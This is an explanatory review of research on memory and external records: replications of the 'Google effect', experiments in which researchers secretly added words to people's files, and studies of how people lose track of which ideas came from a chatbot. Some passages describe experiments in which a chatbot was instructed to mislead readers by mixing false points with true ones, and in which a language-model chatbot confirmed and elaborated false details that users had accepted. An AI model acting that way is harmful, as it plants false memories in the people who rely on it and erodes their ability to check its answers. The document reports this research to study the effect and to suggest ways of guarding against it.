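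Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"*, changed all of these things and still did not find the effect. He tested 117 people in Germany and analysed the 89 who were no older than 44. The data were five times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. Yet 73% of those who answered a follow-up question said they would normally look up a hard question online, so people evidently do turn to the internet for answers, even if a colour-naming task does not detect it.

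Hesselmann also found problems in the original analysis. The main result came from only four words (Google, Yahoo, Target and Nike), and each student's reaction time to each word in each condition came from a single key press. The original researchers did not explain why they picked those four words. They also gave the number of students as 46 in one place, though their statistics fit 69 better. *No evidence for priming computer terms and question difficulty* (Shaw, 2022) reports another failure to reproduce the result.

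The difference in recall between saved and erased statements has replicated better. Two later experiments, one of them using ten topics of trivia, reproduced it when a practice round had shown people that saving worked. When practice showed that saving was unreliable, the difference disappeared. Nagam (2023), in *Internet use, users, and cognition*, found it again in 20 middle-school pupils, who recalled about 25% of the statements they thought the computer would erase and 14% of the others. The sample was tiny, but the result agrees with the larger body of work.

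Nagam's results give less support to the finding about folders. Sparrow and colleagues had asked people to recall the statements unaided, but had given them a reminder of each statement when asking for its folder. Nagam gave pupils a reminder in both cases, and they recalled 31% of the statements and 35% of the folders, a difference that could easily be chance. The folder question was also easier to guess, because it had only five possible answers. An experiment with 22 pupils cannot refute the original, but the popular claim that people remember where to find things better than the things themselves now has little evidence to support it.

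### Expecting access, or paying less attention?

People might forget what they save because they expect to get it back, or because saving it makes them pay less attention to it. In *The cost of saving*, Lurie, Fabrizio and Westerman (2025) showed students pictures of artworks and later asked them to pick out each one from among two similar pictures. In one experiment, the students got 76% right for works they had only looked at, 63% for works they had photographed and 54% for works they had captured in a screenshot. They cite an earlier study by Soares and Storm in which taking a photo impaired memory even when people deleted it immediately and so could not expect to consult it later. Soares and Storm suggested that people may disengage because taking the photo makes them feel that they have already absorbed what they saw.

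A cleaner test of expected access has everyone save the information and varies only whether they expect to have it later. *Let it go* (Dupre and Ball, 2026) reviews experiments in which people wrote down words as they studied them. Those who expected to have their notes during the test, but did not get them, remembered fewer words than those who knew from the start that they would have no notes. Since both groups had written the words down, the difference seems to come from the expectation.

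Dupre and Ball's own experiment suggests that this kind of trust takes time to develop. They asked 320 students to watch for certain words during another task, press the space bar when one appeared, and type the word that went with it. In the first of two sessions, students who expected on-screen reminders always got them, but still thought about the words roughly as often as students who expected none. In the second session, students who felt sure of getting reminders were thinking about the words on about 15% of the occasions when the experimenters asked, compared with 40% for students who expected none.

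The students who had counted on the reminders got 76% of the words right when the reminders appeared, compared with 24% for those without reminders. When the reminders unexpectedly failed to appear, the students who had counted on them got only 15% right, compared with 29% for those who had never had any. Relying on external storage can also free up memory for other things. In other experiments, people who saved one file before studying another remembered the second file better, as long as they could depend on the first being saved.

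### From files to chatbots

Wilson and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that there was still little empirical work on how using AI affects memory. Dolan (2026) describes one trial in *ChatGPT acts as a "cognitive crutch" that weakens memory, new research suggests*. André Barcaui, a business professor in Brazil, gave 120 students up to two weeks to prepare a presentation about AI. He told half of them to use ChatGPT and barred the other half from using chatbots. Only 85 students, in similar proportions from each group, returned for a surprise test 45 days later. The ChatGPT group got 57.5% of the questions right and the other group 68.5%. The ChatGPT group had spent less time on the work (3.2 hours versus 5.8), but a gap remained after Barcaui adjusted for study time.

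The trial does not show that the students relied on ChatGPT to remember the material for them. They may have learned less because the chatbot explained and organised the material for them, whether or not they expected to use it later. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could have everyone study with the same chatbot, lead only half of them to expect it in the test, and then test everyone without it. Wegner's theory predicts that the half who expected the chatbot would do worse.

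*When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (2026) describes a questionnaire by Akgun and Toker that asks people how well they think an AI can think and remember. It also measures specialisation, coordination and credibility (the belief that a partner's information is reliable), which researchers use to assess transactive memory in human teams. A user who trusts a chatbot on every subject could score high on credibility without knowing which subjects the chatbot gets wrong. *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little* (2026) cites work by McWilliams and Randolph in which transactive memory increased trust in AI systems, but that doesn't show whether that trust is warranted.

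An experimenter could test whether users learn a chatbot's weak subjects by giving them one that is reliable on geography but unreliable on law, and letting them see the correct answers for a while. Users whose mental directory records the chatbot's reliability by subject would stop relying on it for law but not for geography, while users with a single entry for the whole chatbot would become a little warier of both.

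On this evidence, two claims about chatbots rest on analogy. The first, that people remember less because they expect a chatbot to hold the information, extends results about files, notes and reminders, which return exactly what was stored. The second, that people keep track of what a chatbot knows subject by subject, extends results about couples and work groups, whose members can see each other fail. The comparison with search engines adds less support than its fame suggests, because the best-supported "Google" experiment involved saved statements and no searching.

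### Partner, tool or store?

Researchers also disagree about whether an AI could be a transactive partner even in principle. Rubin (2025), in *Teamwork makes the dream work*, considers it an open question whether teams of people and AI can develop transactive memory. The philosophers Heersmink and Sutton had already rejected the idea that the internet could be a transactive partner. Their main reason, as Wilson and colleagues explain, was that information generally flows only one way. Readers don't negotiate with a website over who will remember what.

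Wilson and colleagues think chatbots weaken this objection. A user can tell a chatbot what to remember, and it can offer a reminder without being asked, so the two can divide the work through conversation. *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* describes a related theory that people bring an AI into their transactive memory once it has shown enough mastery of a task, especially a complex one.

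Discussing who knows what helps only if the answers are accurate. Asking a chatbot which subjects it is good at is a circular check, because the user has to trust the chatbot's answer about itself. Peltokorpi also stresses that members of a human group accept responsibility for their subjects. A chatbot may agree to remember a user's allergies, but it can bring them up next month only if the software saved them.

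Another view is that the AI is an external store that has become part of the user's mind. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with a memory impairment who carries a notebook and looks up facts in it much as other people recall them. They argued that the notebook is part of Otto's memory because he always has it with him, finds things in it easily, trusts it, and has endorsed its contents in the past. Wilson and colleagues suggest that AI may increasingly meet all four conditions, and they count a user's approval of earlier outputs as endorsement.

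That stretches the last condition considerably. Otto accepted each entry when he wrote it down, and he can rely on that acceptance unless someone has tampered with the notebook. A user who approved a chatbot's answer yesterday has not endorsed today's answer, which did not exist until they asked for it. They have only the chatbot's track record, which supports the new answer only to the extent that the subjects are similar.

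AI can also help people learn. Wilson and colleagues discuss scaffolding, which is support that people give up once they can manage alone. A chatbot that teaches someone a memory technique could be a scaffold, but one that tells them every morning where they left their keys probably isn't.

The same product can play several of these roles. A saved chat is an external store, while the model that answers a new question is more like an adviser. If the model invents a court case, users have reason to doubt the other cases it cites. But a user who thinks of the chatbot as a store may treat the invented case like a missing file, which is no reason to doubt the other files in the folder, and go on trusting the rest.

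## What happens when a record or an AI contradicts someone's own memory?

Otto can check an entry in his notebook only against a memory that he knows is poor. Most people face a milder version of this problem when they read their own notes. A shopper who finds "candles" on her list and doesn't remember writing it has to decide whether she forgot or somebody else added it. She will usually decide that she forgot, which is usually correct.

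Anyone who retrieves an answer, whether from memory or from a notebook, has to decide whether to accept it. Arango-Muñoz (2013), in *Scaffolded Memory and Metacognitive Feelings*, calls this the endorsement problem. Michaelian (2012), in *Metacognition and Endorsement*, finds the same problem with any source that gives some wrong answers even when it is working normally, which he says includes memory. So when a memory and a record conflict, the conflict alone doesn't show which of them is wrong.

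Arango-Muñoz thinks that people decide partly by feeling. When they try to remember something, they also get a positive or negative feeling about the result, such as a sense of familiarity. An unfamiliar entry should therefore make the shopper hesitate. Risko, Kelly and colleagues (2019), in *Offloading memory leaves us vulnerable to memory manipulation*, give three reasons why it may not. She probably learned the items poorly because she expected to have the list with her, so the genuine ones may feel just as unfamiliar. She also knows that she forgets what she writes down, which would explain the gap, and her lists have always been right before.

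The second reason, that the person may have forgotten the event, can be persuasive on its own. *On our susceptibility to external memory store manipulation* (Pereira, Kelly and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2007 study in which Scoboria and others told people that a certain childhood event was common and often forgotten. This strengthened people's belief that the event had happened to them, but the study found no matching change in their memories. People can therefore come to believe a record of their past without remembering what it describes.

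Someone may accept a false record for one of three reasons. They may remember that it is wrong but defer to it anyway. They may have no relevant memory. Or the record may have changed what they remember, so that they no longer notice a conflict. An experimenter who only counts how often people accept a false entry can't tell these cases apart.

### Tampering with a list

Risko and colleagues secretly edited people's files. In their first experiment, 72 students heard four lists of about 20 unrelated words, one word every four seconds, and typed each word into a text file. After each list, the screen went dark and they counted backwards by sevens for 30 seconds. They then got the file back and wrote down on paper the words they had heard, rating from 0% to 100% how confident they were that each had been on the list. Only after the fourth list, while the students were counting, a researcher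 at another computer typed an extra word into the file, at the top for half of them and in the middle for the rest.

All 72 students wrote down the added word. Their average confidence that they had heard it was 79% when it was in the middle and 46% when it came first, compared with 89% for the real words on that list. Students were about as confident about an added word in the middle as about a real word in the same place (81%). They were also less sure of real words at the top of the list (70%), so tampering explains only part of the 46%.

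Copying a word did not always mean believing it. Nineteen students, 17 of them with the word at the top, wrote it down but gave it 0% confidence. They may have thought the task was to copy the file and that they could include an extra word without penalty. Or they may have assumed they had heard the word because it was in the file, and used the rating only to report that they didn't remember it. Either way, they relied on the file despite clearly sensing that something was wrong. From the written lists alone, researchers would have counted all 72 as fooled.

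Later questions showed that more students had some sense of the truth than had volunteered it. When the researchers asked whether anything had stood out in the final list, 56% of those with the word at the top and 86% of those with it in the middle gave no sign of having noticed it. The researchers then said that they might have added a word and asked the students to pick it out. This time, 53% of the first group and 28% of the second got it right, compared with about 5% expected from guessing. Since 86% of the second group had leaned towards accepting the word, at least one in seven of that group had done so and later identified it as the fake. Some of those were lucky guesses, but the other students remembered something useful and did not use it until they were told that a word might have been added.

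The third experiment involved no copying. With their files open, 120 students judged the words one at a time as "definitely" or "probably" on the list or not on it. They accepted the added word about 78% of the time, nearly always as "definitely" on the list, and the real words 98% of the time. The added word's position no longer mattered. Students who accepted an added word in the middle took about 1.6 seconds, compared with 1.1 seconds for a real word in that position, which suggests that the added word struck some of them as slightly odd. But Pereira and colleagues point out that all the other words in these tests were real, so some students may have got into the habit of saying yes.

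### What the students remembered without the file

The second and third experiments ended with a surprise test. The students lost access to their files, counted backwards again, and then said, for each of a series of words, whether they had heard it on the final list. All 40 students in the second experiment had the added word in the middle. The table shows how often students in each experiment said yes.

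| | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Real words from the final list | 66% | 70% |
| The added word | 60% | 45% (middle) or 50% (top) |
| Words from the list before | 40% | 35% |
| Words from the first list | 16% | 18% |
| New words | 2.5% | 4% |

The students now thought they remembered hearing a word that nobody had read out. In the second experiment, they accepted it about as often as the real words. With only 40 people and one added word each, that comparison could easily miss a moderate difference, and the larger third experiment did find one. The added word was familiar because the students had all seen it in the file a few minutes earlier, but they misremembered where they had come across it. They made similar mistakes about words from the previous list. The difference between how often they accepted those words and the added one was not statistically significant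 in either experiment after correcting for the number of comparisons.

Rejecting the added word at first only partly protected people from accepting it later. In the third experiment, when people answered from memory, 54% of those who had accepted the word with the file open accepted it again, and 26% of those who had rejected it now accepted it. This result is exploratory and based on fewer than 30 rejections, but 26% is far above the rate for new words, so merely reading a false entry may be enough to create a false memory.

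Trusting the file was quite reasonable. Failing to remember a word is some evidence that it is fake, but the more real words a person also forgets, the weaker that evidence is. In the third experiment, students failed to recognise 30% of the real words and 96% of the new ones, so failing to recognise a word roughly triples the odds that it is fake. Someone who starts out 99.9% sure that a word in their own file is real should still be about 99.7% sure after failing to recognise it. Even if they knew that one word in a list of 20 was fake, a word they didn't recognise would still have about an 86% chance of being real. These figures are only a rough guide because they come from a test that students took after seeing the words a second time.

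Most of this research therefore shows people filling a gap in memory. People don't memorize the words they didn't hear, so the students could only use a word's unfamiliarity to infer that it was not on the original list. The students who gave the word 0% confidence came closest to overruling a memory.

Contradicting something people have already reported is a stronger test. Risko and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Cochran and others in which people saw a crime and then answered questions about it, for example by picking the culprit from a line-up. The researchers later showed them doctored versions of their own answers, such as a different face they had supposedly chosen. When people reported on the crime again, the doctored answers influenced what they said. Because they had earlier given a different answer, a failure to form a memory can't fully explain this influence, although some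 of the first answers may have been guesses.

### Do warnings make people better at spotting the added word?

Pereira and colleagues used the same method to test two ways of protecting people. One was to tell them that somebody had tampered with their file. The other was to warn them that they would lose access to it, so that they would try harder to remember the words.

In the first experiment, the researchers added a word to the fourth list given to each of 32 students. They then told the students which word it was, asked whether they had noticed it, and tampered with the fifth list as well. They repeated this online with 160 people in the second experiment, but told only half of them about the tampering. They also asked participants to type only the words they thought had been on the original list, which made blind copying less likely. The third experiment, with another 160 people online,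 had one tampered list. Before that list, the researchers told half of the participants that they would not get their list back for the test, but then gave it back anyway.

The table compares the added word with the real word just before it. Its last column shows how many people could pick out the added word when asked.

| | Accepted the added word | Accepted the real word | Picked out the added word |
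|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, before the notice | 94% | 100% | not asked |
| First experiment, after the notice | 72% | 100% | 34% |
| Second experiment, fifth list, no notice | 58% | 88% | 41% |
| Second experiment, fifth list, after a notice | 41% | 90% | 58% |
| Third experiment, no warning | 66% | 94% | 54% |
| Third experiment, warned of losing the list | 44% | 91% | 75% |

Both measures helped. In the second experiment, the people who received a notice had accepted the added word 78% of the time on the list before it. Minutes later, 41% still accepted another fake word, even though the notice had identified the earlier one and made it clear that the researchers edited files.

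The notice also produced some evidence that people accept entries they doubt. When the researchers revealed the first added word in the second experiment, 40% of those they told said they had noticed it, but only 22% had left it out of their answers. At least one in six had therefore typed a word they later said they had spotted. Some of them may have recognized it only in hindsight, because the question told them which word was fake.

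It is harder to tell whether people became better at distinguishing real words from fake ones or only more cautious. Their nearly unchanged acceptance of real words suggests better discrimination. The notified group's acceptance of the added word fell from 78% to 41%. Under the equal-width bell curves used to define d′, caution alone would also have lowered its acceptance of real words from 93% to about 68%, but the group still accepted 90%.

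That calculation depends on the shape of the curves, though. If people remember most of the real words strongly, they can demand more evidence before accepting any word and still accept nearly all the real ones. Pereira and colleagues use a model by Goldsmith and Koriat in which a person first judges how likely an item is to be right and then compares that judgement with a threshold. They suggest that a notice might raise the threshold or might make people compare the words more carefully. The rate for real words was already so close to 100% that it had little room to improve.

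Asking people to pick out the fake word avoids this problem, because even cautious people have to choose one. Those who expected to lose their list did clearly better at this, with 75% right compared with 54%. They also said they had relied more on their own memory. They probably did better because they had learned the words better and so had more to compare the file with. Suspicion about the list's surprise return is a less likely explanation, because they were not significantly more likely than the others to think that somebody had added a word.

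There is weaker evidence that people told about the tampering were better at spotting the fake. They picked it out 58% of the time, compared with 41% for the others, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The first experiment had no comparison group for this question.

Caution seems to explain why some individuals did better than others. In the second experiment, people who left out the first added word had accepted only 80% of the real words on the three earlier lists, compared with 93% for everyone else. The figures in the third experiment were similar (78% and 92%). Many of those who caught the fake rejected more words in general, including real ones.

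The experiments don't show whether people would give a chatbot the same benefit of the doubt as they give these files, because a chatbot's answer is not a copy of something the user once stored.

### Chatbots that supply false details

People could change each other's memories long before chatbots existed. The psychologist Elizabeth Loftus showed that witnesses to a filmed car accident gave different estimates of speed depending on whether the questioner said the cars had "smashed" or "contacted" each other. In a later experiment, about a quarter of participants came to report a false childhood memory of being lost in a shopping mall, and a larger replication found 35%. Loftus has since worked with researchers at the MIT Media Lab on three experiments that use AI to supply the false information.

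In the first study, *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a video of a robbery and then asked them questions, five of which were misleading. Flam (2025) reports in *AI doesn’t just lie — it can make you believe it* that one question was about a security camera near where the robbers had parked their car, though they had arrived on foot. Some people answered in a survey, some to a scripted chatbot, and some to a chatbot that ran on a language model. When people accepted a false detail, the language model chatbot could confirm it, repeat it and explain why it mattered.

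According to the MIT Media Lab, the language-model chatbot produced more than three times as many false memories as the control condition and 1.7 times as many as the survey. It misled people in 36.4% of their responses. A week later, the number of these false memories had not changed, and those users were still more confident in them than the control group was in its own. The survey comparison matters most because people in that group also answered misleading questions, so the difference suggests that the chatbot's replies added to the effect of the questions.

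Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), in *Slip Through the Chat*, then tested a chatbot instructed to mislead. They had 180 people each read one of three articles, about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in the UK. After a short unrelated task, they divided the participants into five groups of 36. One group did nothing more. Two groups read an AI-written summary of the article, honest for one group and misleading for the other. The remaining two discussed the article with a chatbot, again either honest or misleading. The misleading versions mixed false points with true ones.

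Everyone then answered 15 questions about whether particular points had appeared in the article, ten about its real content and five about the misinformation. *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that people who had talked to the misleading chatbot had the most false memories and the fewest correct ones. The honest chatbot served as a control, showing that discussing an article does not by itself produce the same errors.

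The effect of the misleading summary is less clear. According to the paper's abstract, it increased false memories, but Hedrih describes an increase small enough to be chance. In both accounts, the misleading conversation did more damage. This may be because a chatbot can confirm and build on a person's mistakes, as the researchers had observed earlier, or because people pay more attention to a conversation than to a summary.

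People who talked to the misleading chatbot were also less confident in what they remembered than people in the other groups that used AI. Some may have sensed a conflict between the chatbot and the article without being able to resolve it. The experiment can't confirm this, because nobody tested what they remembered before the chat. A person who wrongly said a point was in the article may have overruled a correct memory, never taken in that part of the article, or mixed up the article with the conversation.

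Readers were tested immediately, on articles that had no personal importance to them, and could not reread the text. The chatbot, which ran on the 2024 model GPT-4o, had also been instructed to deceive them. The result shows what a misleading chatbot can do to a reader's memory, but it is weak evidence of how often ordinary chatbots do the same by accident.

### AI-edited photographs

A photograph can contradict a specific memory, such as whether a bride was smiling. In *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), 200 people in the United States spent two minutes looking at 24 photographs of subjects such as weddings, politicians and landscapes. They then played Pac-Man for two minutes before seeing a second set of 24 images or videos labelled "AI-enhanced". The first group saw the original photographs again. The second saw a set in which AI had altered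 12 of them, for example by adding a military vehicle, changing someone's expression or removing signs of melting ice. The third saw five-second AI videos made from the originals, and the fourth saw AI videos made from the altered set.

The participants then answered a question about each original photograph, with the relevant part hidden. The table shows their average number of wrong answers about the 12 photographs that the researchers had chosen to edit.

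| Second set of pictures | Wrong answers out of 12 | Compared with the originals |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 2.27 | 1.00 |
| Videos of the originals | 2.84 | 1.25 times |
| Edited photographs | 3.77 | 1.67 times |
| Videos of the edited photographs | 4.64 | 2.05 times |

The widely quoted figure of 2.05 means people were wrong about 39% of the details instead of 19%. The results for edited photographs and for videos of them were clearly different from the control group's, but the increase for videos of the originals could be due to chance. The groups did about equally well on the other 12 photographs, which were unedited, so the fourth group did not simply have worse memories. Its members were also more confident in their wrong answers than the control group, averaging 5.4 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.5.

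Pataranutaporn and colleagues counted every wrong answer as a false memory, but even the control group, which saw no false information, averaged 2.27 errors. The control group also saw the original photographs twice, while the group shown edited photographs saw the original version of the altered details only once. Some of the gap between the groups may therefore come from the control group's extra practice, and testing a group that saw no second set of photographs would show how much.

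The participants saw each photograph for about five seconds on the first viewing. Many may never have noticed the bride's expression, so the edited picture would have been their only information about it. Others may have noticed it but lost the memory, or remembered it but trusted the picture more. People who saw videos of edited photographs gave 2.7 fewer correct answers than the control group and said "unsure" about as often, so their extra errors mostly replaced correct answers. Altered memories could explain this, but so could gaps in memory that the control group filled on its second viewing.

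People made these errors despite the "AI-enhanced" label, and even though the researchers had told them at the start that they would see "filtered" versions of the photographs. Every group got the label, so the study can't show whether it reduced the errors. "AI-enhanced" is also a mild description of a picture with an army vehicle added to it, and people couldn't tell from the label what had changed. People who distrusted the media and official institutions were not significantly less prone to errors, which suggests that general suspicion doesn't offer much protection.

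An experimenter could separate the explanations by asking people about the bride before showing them the edited picture, then asking again with the picture in view and letting them choose whether to trust it or themselves. Someone who still remembered the smile but chose the picture would be overruling their memory. A final test without the picture could then show whether they had also forgotten the smile. None of the three AI experiments recorded people's memories at each of these points.

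### Memory as a compromised check

A false memory also makes later checks less reliable. In the third experiment by Risko and colleagues, students were about 17 times as likely to say they had heard a word from the original list as a new word, so recognising a word was strong evidence that it had been on the list. But they were only about one and a half times as likely to recognise a word from the list as one that a researcher had added to their file, so once they had read an added word, recognising it was weak evidence that it had been on the list.

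The same could happen to someone who reads a chatbot's account of a meeting and then checks it against their own memory. If the account has already changed that memory, the check is nearly circular, because they are comparing the account with a memory it altered. It would not feel circular to them, since, as Pataranutaporn told Flam, "people don't usually question their own memory".

Michaelian (2012), in *(Social) Metacognition and (Self-)Trust*, argues that memory is reliable largely because people monitor it, and that monitoring other people does little to make their testimony reliable. He rejects the intuitive view that people can simply trust themselves but must watch others for signs of dishonesty. If he is right, a false detail that feels like a memory has got past the monitoring that matters most. People who want to use their memory as an independent check on an AI would therefore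 do better to write down what they remember before they read its answer.

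## Do people remember which ideas came from the AI?

An accurate memory can also be a poor check on an AI, because the memory may have come from the AI. Suppose a student learns from a chatbot that a treaty sets a two-year limit, then forgets where she learned it. If she asks the chatbot about the treaty again, its answer will match what she remembers. This match is almost no evidence that the limit is correct, but she can only recognize that if she remembers that the chatbot was her source.

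### Memories without labels

The main theory of how people judge the origin of a memory is the source monitoring framework, which Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay set out in *Source Monitoring* (1993). It holds that memories don't usually include a record of their origin, so people infer it from what they remember, such as sights, sounds, places, feelings and the thoughts they had at the time. Marcia Johnson and Karen Mitchell explain in an encyclopedia entry, also called *Source Monitoring*, that memories of things people saw or heard tend to have more sensory detail, while memories of imagined things contain more traces of mental effort. For example, someone who can't tell whether they took a pill or only thought about taking it might try to recall the glass of water they would have drunk with it.

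Most of these judgements are quick. People can also reason about whether a memory is plausible, for example by realising that Frank can't have been talking to Paul at the party because he was out of town. They usually do this only if a mistake would have serious consequences. Mistakes are more common when people were distracted as the memory formed or when the possible sources are similar. People also confuse what they heard with what they inferred. After hearing that a man dropped a delicate glass pitcher, they often remember hearing that he broke it.

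Recognising a piece of information is easier than identifying its source, as Tanyas, Liss and Kuhlmann (2024) note in *Information accumulation on the item versus source test of source monitoring*. A claim can therefore still seem familiar long after a person has forgotten where it came from.

The framework gives two reasons to expect that people will have trouble remembering which ideas came from a chatbot. A chatbot's answers on every subject appear in the same window and in much the same style, so memories of them contain few distinctive details. Rewriting an answer or building on it also takes the kind of mental effort that people treat as a sign of their own thinking.

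### What a forgotten source does to a check

Suppose the student at first thinks the two-year limit is as likely to be true as false. The chatbot is nine times as likely to assert such a claim if it is true as if it is false, so after reading the answer she should be 90% sure. A week later she asks again and gets the same answer. This is a circular check, so she should still be about 90% sure. But if she has forgotten that her belief came from the chatbot, she may count the answer as new evidence, multiply the odds by nine again and become almost 99% sure.

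People tend to overlook when several sources share an origin. They are about as confident in a conclusion when the sources all took it from one original as when the sources drew on several independent originals.

Forgetting the source also makes mistakes harder to correct. If the student later learns that the chatbot is unreliable on treaties, she should become less sure of all its claims about them, but she can do this only for the claims she knows came from it.

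### Ideas with and without a chatbot

In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) tested how well people remember what an AI contributed to their work. Their 184 participants lived in Britain or the United States, and about three quarters used AI tools at least several times a week. Each person listed five ideas for each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the ocean, using one to three keywords per idea. They worked alone on four of the problems, and for the other four they could enter only text copied from a chatbot, which ran on the 2025 model GPT-4.1 mini. They then wrote a sentence about each idea, using the chatbot for every other idea.

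About six days later, the participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence, they said whether they remembered working on it. If they did, they also said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI, and how sure they were. The screen showed the problem and the sentence but not the original keywords. Fewer than one in ten had guessed that the session would test their memory of the work.

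| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence | Confidence about the idea (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self | Self | 92.4% | 91.5% | 85 |
| AI | Self | 37.7% | 79.0% | 80 |
| Self | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% | 80 |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% | 79 |

When people wrote a sentence from an idea the AI had supplied, they credited the AI with the idea only 38% of the time, which is worse than chance, and otherwise claimed it as their own. They also credited the AI with 36% of the ideas they had thought of themselves but used the AI to write up.

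People seem to have inferred who had the idea from who wrote the sentence. Someone who used only this rule would be right only when the idea and the sentence came from the same source. Judging from the rates in the table, the rule had a large influence, though participants didn't rely on it alone. They were about 35 percentage points more likely to claim an idea if they had written the sentence, and about 37 points more likely if the idea really was theirs.

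The results for consistent work therefore overstate how well people remembered. Zindulka and colleagues suggest that people who have to rely on memory should do a task either entirely alone or entirely with AI. That may well help, but partly because more of their guesses would be right.

Across the four conditions, people claimed about 60% of the ideas they were asked about as their own, though only half were. But they mistook the AI's sentences for their own about as often as they made the opposite mistake. They were also less likely to remember working on an item if the AI had supplied both the idea and the sentence (88%) than if they had supplied both themselves (98%).

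Zindulka and colleagues separated memory from guessing with a multinomial processing tree, a model that treats each answer as the result of several steps and estimates a probability for each. The person first recognises the item or doesn't. If they do, they either remember its source or guess it. The model estimated that people recognised 86% of the items they had worked on, and that they remembered the source of 39% of the ideas and 62% of the sentences they recognised. When they guessed, they chose "AI" 43% of the time for ideas and 60% of the time for sentences.

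People may have done better on sentences because the sentences were on the screen. More than half of the participants said they had used clues such as tone, grammar or length. The low figure for ideas is harder to dismiss. Assuming that an idea came from the same source as its sentence can't have raised the figure much, because the experiment paired each kind of idea about equally often with each kind of sentence. However, the model fits the data imperfectly. It treats ideas and sentences separately because a joint version failed to reproduce how closely the two answers were related.

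People had little sense of when they were wrong. In the condition where they got only 38% of the ideas right, their confidence still averaged 80 out of 100 and was almost unrelated to whether they were right. At the end, they overestimated their overall scores by about 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences.

The percentages in the table are estimates from a statistical model, and the differences between the rows are more trustworthy than the exact levels. The overall rate for sentences was 73%, lower than any of the four rates in the table, perhaps because it counts unrecognised sentences as errors.

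A bigger limitation is that nobody in the experiment worked with another person. People also unknowingly claim human partners' ideas in brainstorming sessions, so the "AI memory gap" might be much the same with a colleague. The participants were also collecting suggestions, which they did not have to believe. Someone who asks a chatbot for a fact may pay either more or less attention to where it came from.

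People also fail to credit an AI for reasons other than forgetting. Zindulka and colleagues cite earlier work by Draxler and others, in which people felt little ownership of AI-written text but still didn't name the AI as its author.

### Do readers notice that an AI wrote something?

In ordinary reading, people may never record that a claim came from an AI. *Who—or What—Told You?* (Metzger, Bühler and colleagues, 2026) tested this at the University of Mannheim with 101 German speakers. The researchers asked participants to imagine preparing for a pub quiz and described six websites, three with content written by AI, like ChatGPT, and three with content written by humans, like Wikipedia. Participants then read 84 trivia statements, each in a simplified screenshot of one of the sites. In a surprise test, they saw these statements mixed with 42 new ones and had to say whether each was new and,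 if not, which site it came from.

The "Who Said What?" method dates from 1978, and psychologists have used it to test whether people spontaneously sort others by characteristics such as gender or age. It relies on the mistakes people make when they try to recall who said something. Someone who remembers that an AI wrote a statement, but not that it came from ChatGPT, will guess one of the AI sites, such as Gemini, while someone who remembers neither might name any site. Two of the five possible wrong answers are AI sites, so if people guessed evenly, about 40% of their errors would fall on those two. A higher share would suggest that they had noticed the kind of author. Metzger and colleagues also used a processing tree, which corrects for uneven guessing and for statements that people only guessed they had seen before.

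The participants were good at telling old statements from new ones, detecting an estimated 79% without guessing. They remembered the exact site for only 1% of the recognised statements from AI sites and 5% of those from human sites. When they had forgotten the site, they still remembered that a human had written 12% of the human-written statements, but remembered that an AI had written 0% of the AI-written ones. The estimate of zero has a standard error of six points, so they may have remembered AI authorship occasionally.

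The participants had hardly noticed the websites, so these results don't show that people ignore AI authorship in particular. Metzger and colleagues acknowledge this and plan a follow-up that makes the sources more prominent. The participants also had no reason to care which site had supplied a piece of trivia. But much everyday reading is like this too, and people can't later discount a claim because of its source if they never noticed the source.

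Metzger and colleagues cite several studies in which people tend to trust a text less when they know or believe that an AI wrote it. So a reader might doubt a claim while looking at the chatbot's name, then accept it a week later after forgetting the source. Metzger and colleagues also cite research on human sources that links lower trust with stricter source monitoring. If the same is true of AI, the users who trust a chatbot most will be the worst at remembering which ideas came from it.

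### Taking the internet's knowledge for one's own

Even before chatbots became common, people had trouble separating what they knew from what they could look up online. In 2015, Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil reported that searching the web for answers on one subject made people more confident that they could answer questions on another. Flanagin and Lew (2022), in *Individual Inferences in Web-Based Information Environments*, give the example of people who looked up the phases of the moon and then felt better able to answer questions about American history than people who had relied on memory. Reading about the moon can't have taught them American history, so the extra confidence didn't come from learning.

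In *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, Eliseev and Marsh (2023) replicated across four experiments the finding that people who search for explanations rate their own ability to explain things higher than people who read the same explanations without searching. The difference therefore seems to come from searching rather than the information itself.

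*People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own* (Ward, 2021) reports eight experiments with 1,917 people, which Sanchez (2022) describes in *People attribute information they found online to their own memory*. In the first experiment, people answered ten general-knowledge questions either with Google or on their own. The Google users got more questions right and also rated their own memory more highly. In the next two experiments, Google users predicted higher scores for themselves on a second test without Google than the others did. When they took such a test, they did no better. These predictions are stronger evidence than the self-ratings, because someone who rates their memory highly might be including their ability to look things up.

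Having people write down their own answers before searching removed the effect, and so did delaying Google's results by 25 seconds. Ward's explanation is that Google usually responds so quickly that people don't have time to find out what they don't know. "We’re seeing that people even forget that they Googled a question," he says in *We’re Not as Smart as Google Makes Us Think We Are*, an article from Texas McCombs at his university.

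A high score may also raise people's confidence without confusing them about where any particular answer came from. In another experiment, Ward told some people who had worked without Google that they had got eight out of ten questions right. Those who believed him were as confident in their memory as the Google users. This fits his view that Google users take credit for their scores, but it doesn't show that they misremember where their answers came from.

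Only the last experiment tested source memory directly. People answered 50 questions using their own knowledge, Google, or a link to the relevant Wikipedia page. They later saw these questions mixed with 20 new ones and said where they had found each answer. Google users were less accurate than Wikipedia users and more often credited themselves with answers they had found online. The source monitoring framework predicts this because a Wikipedia page surrounds the answer with details that can later help someone remember reading it.

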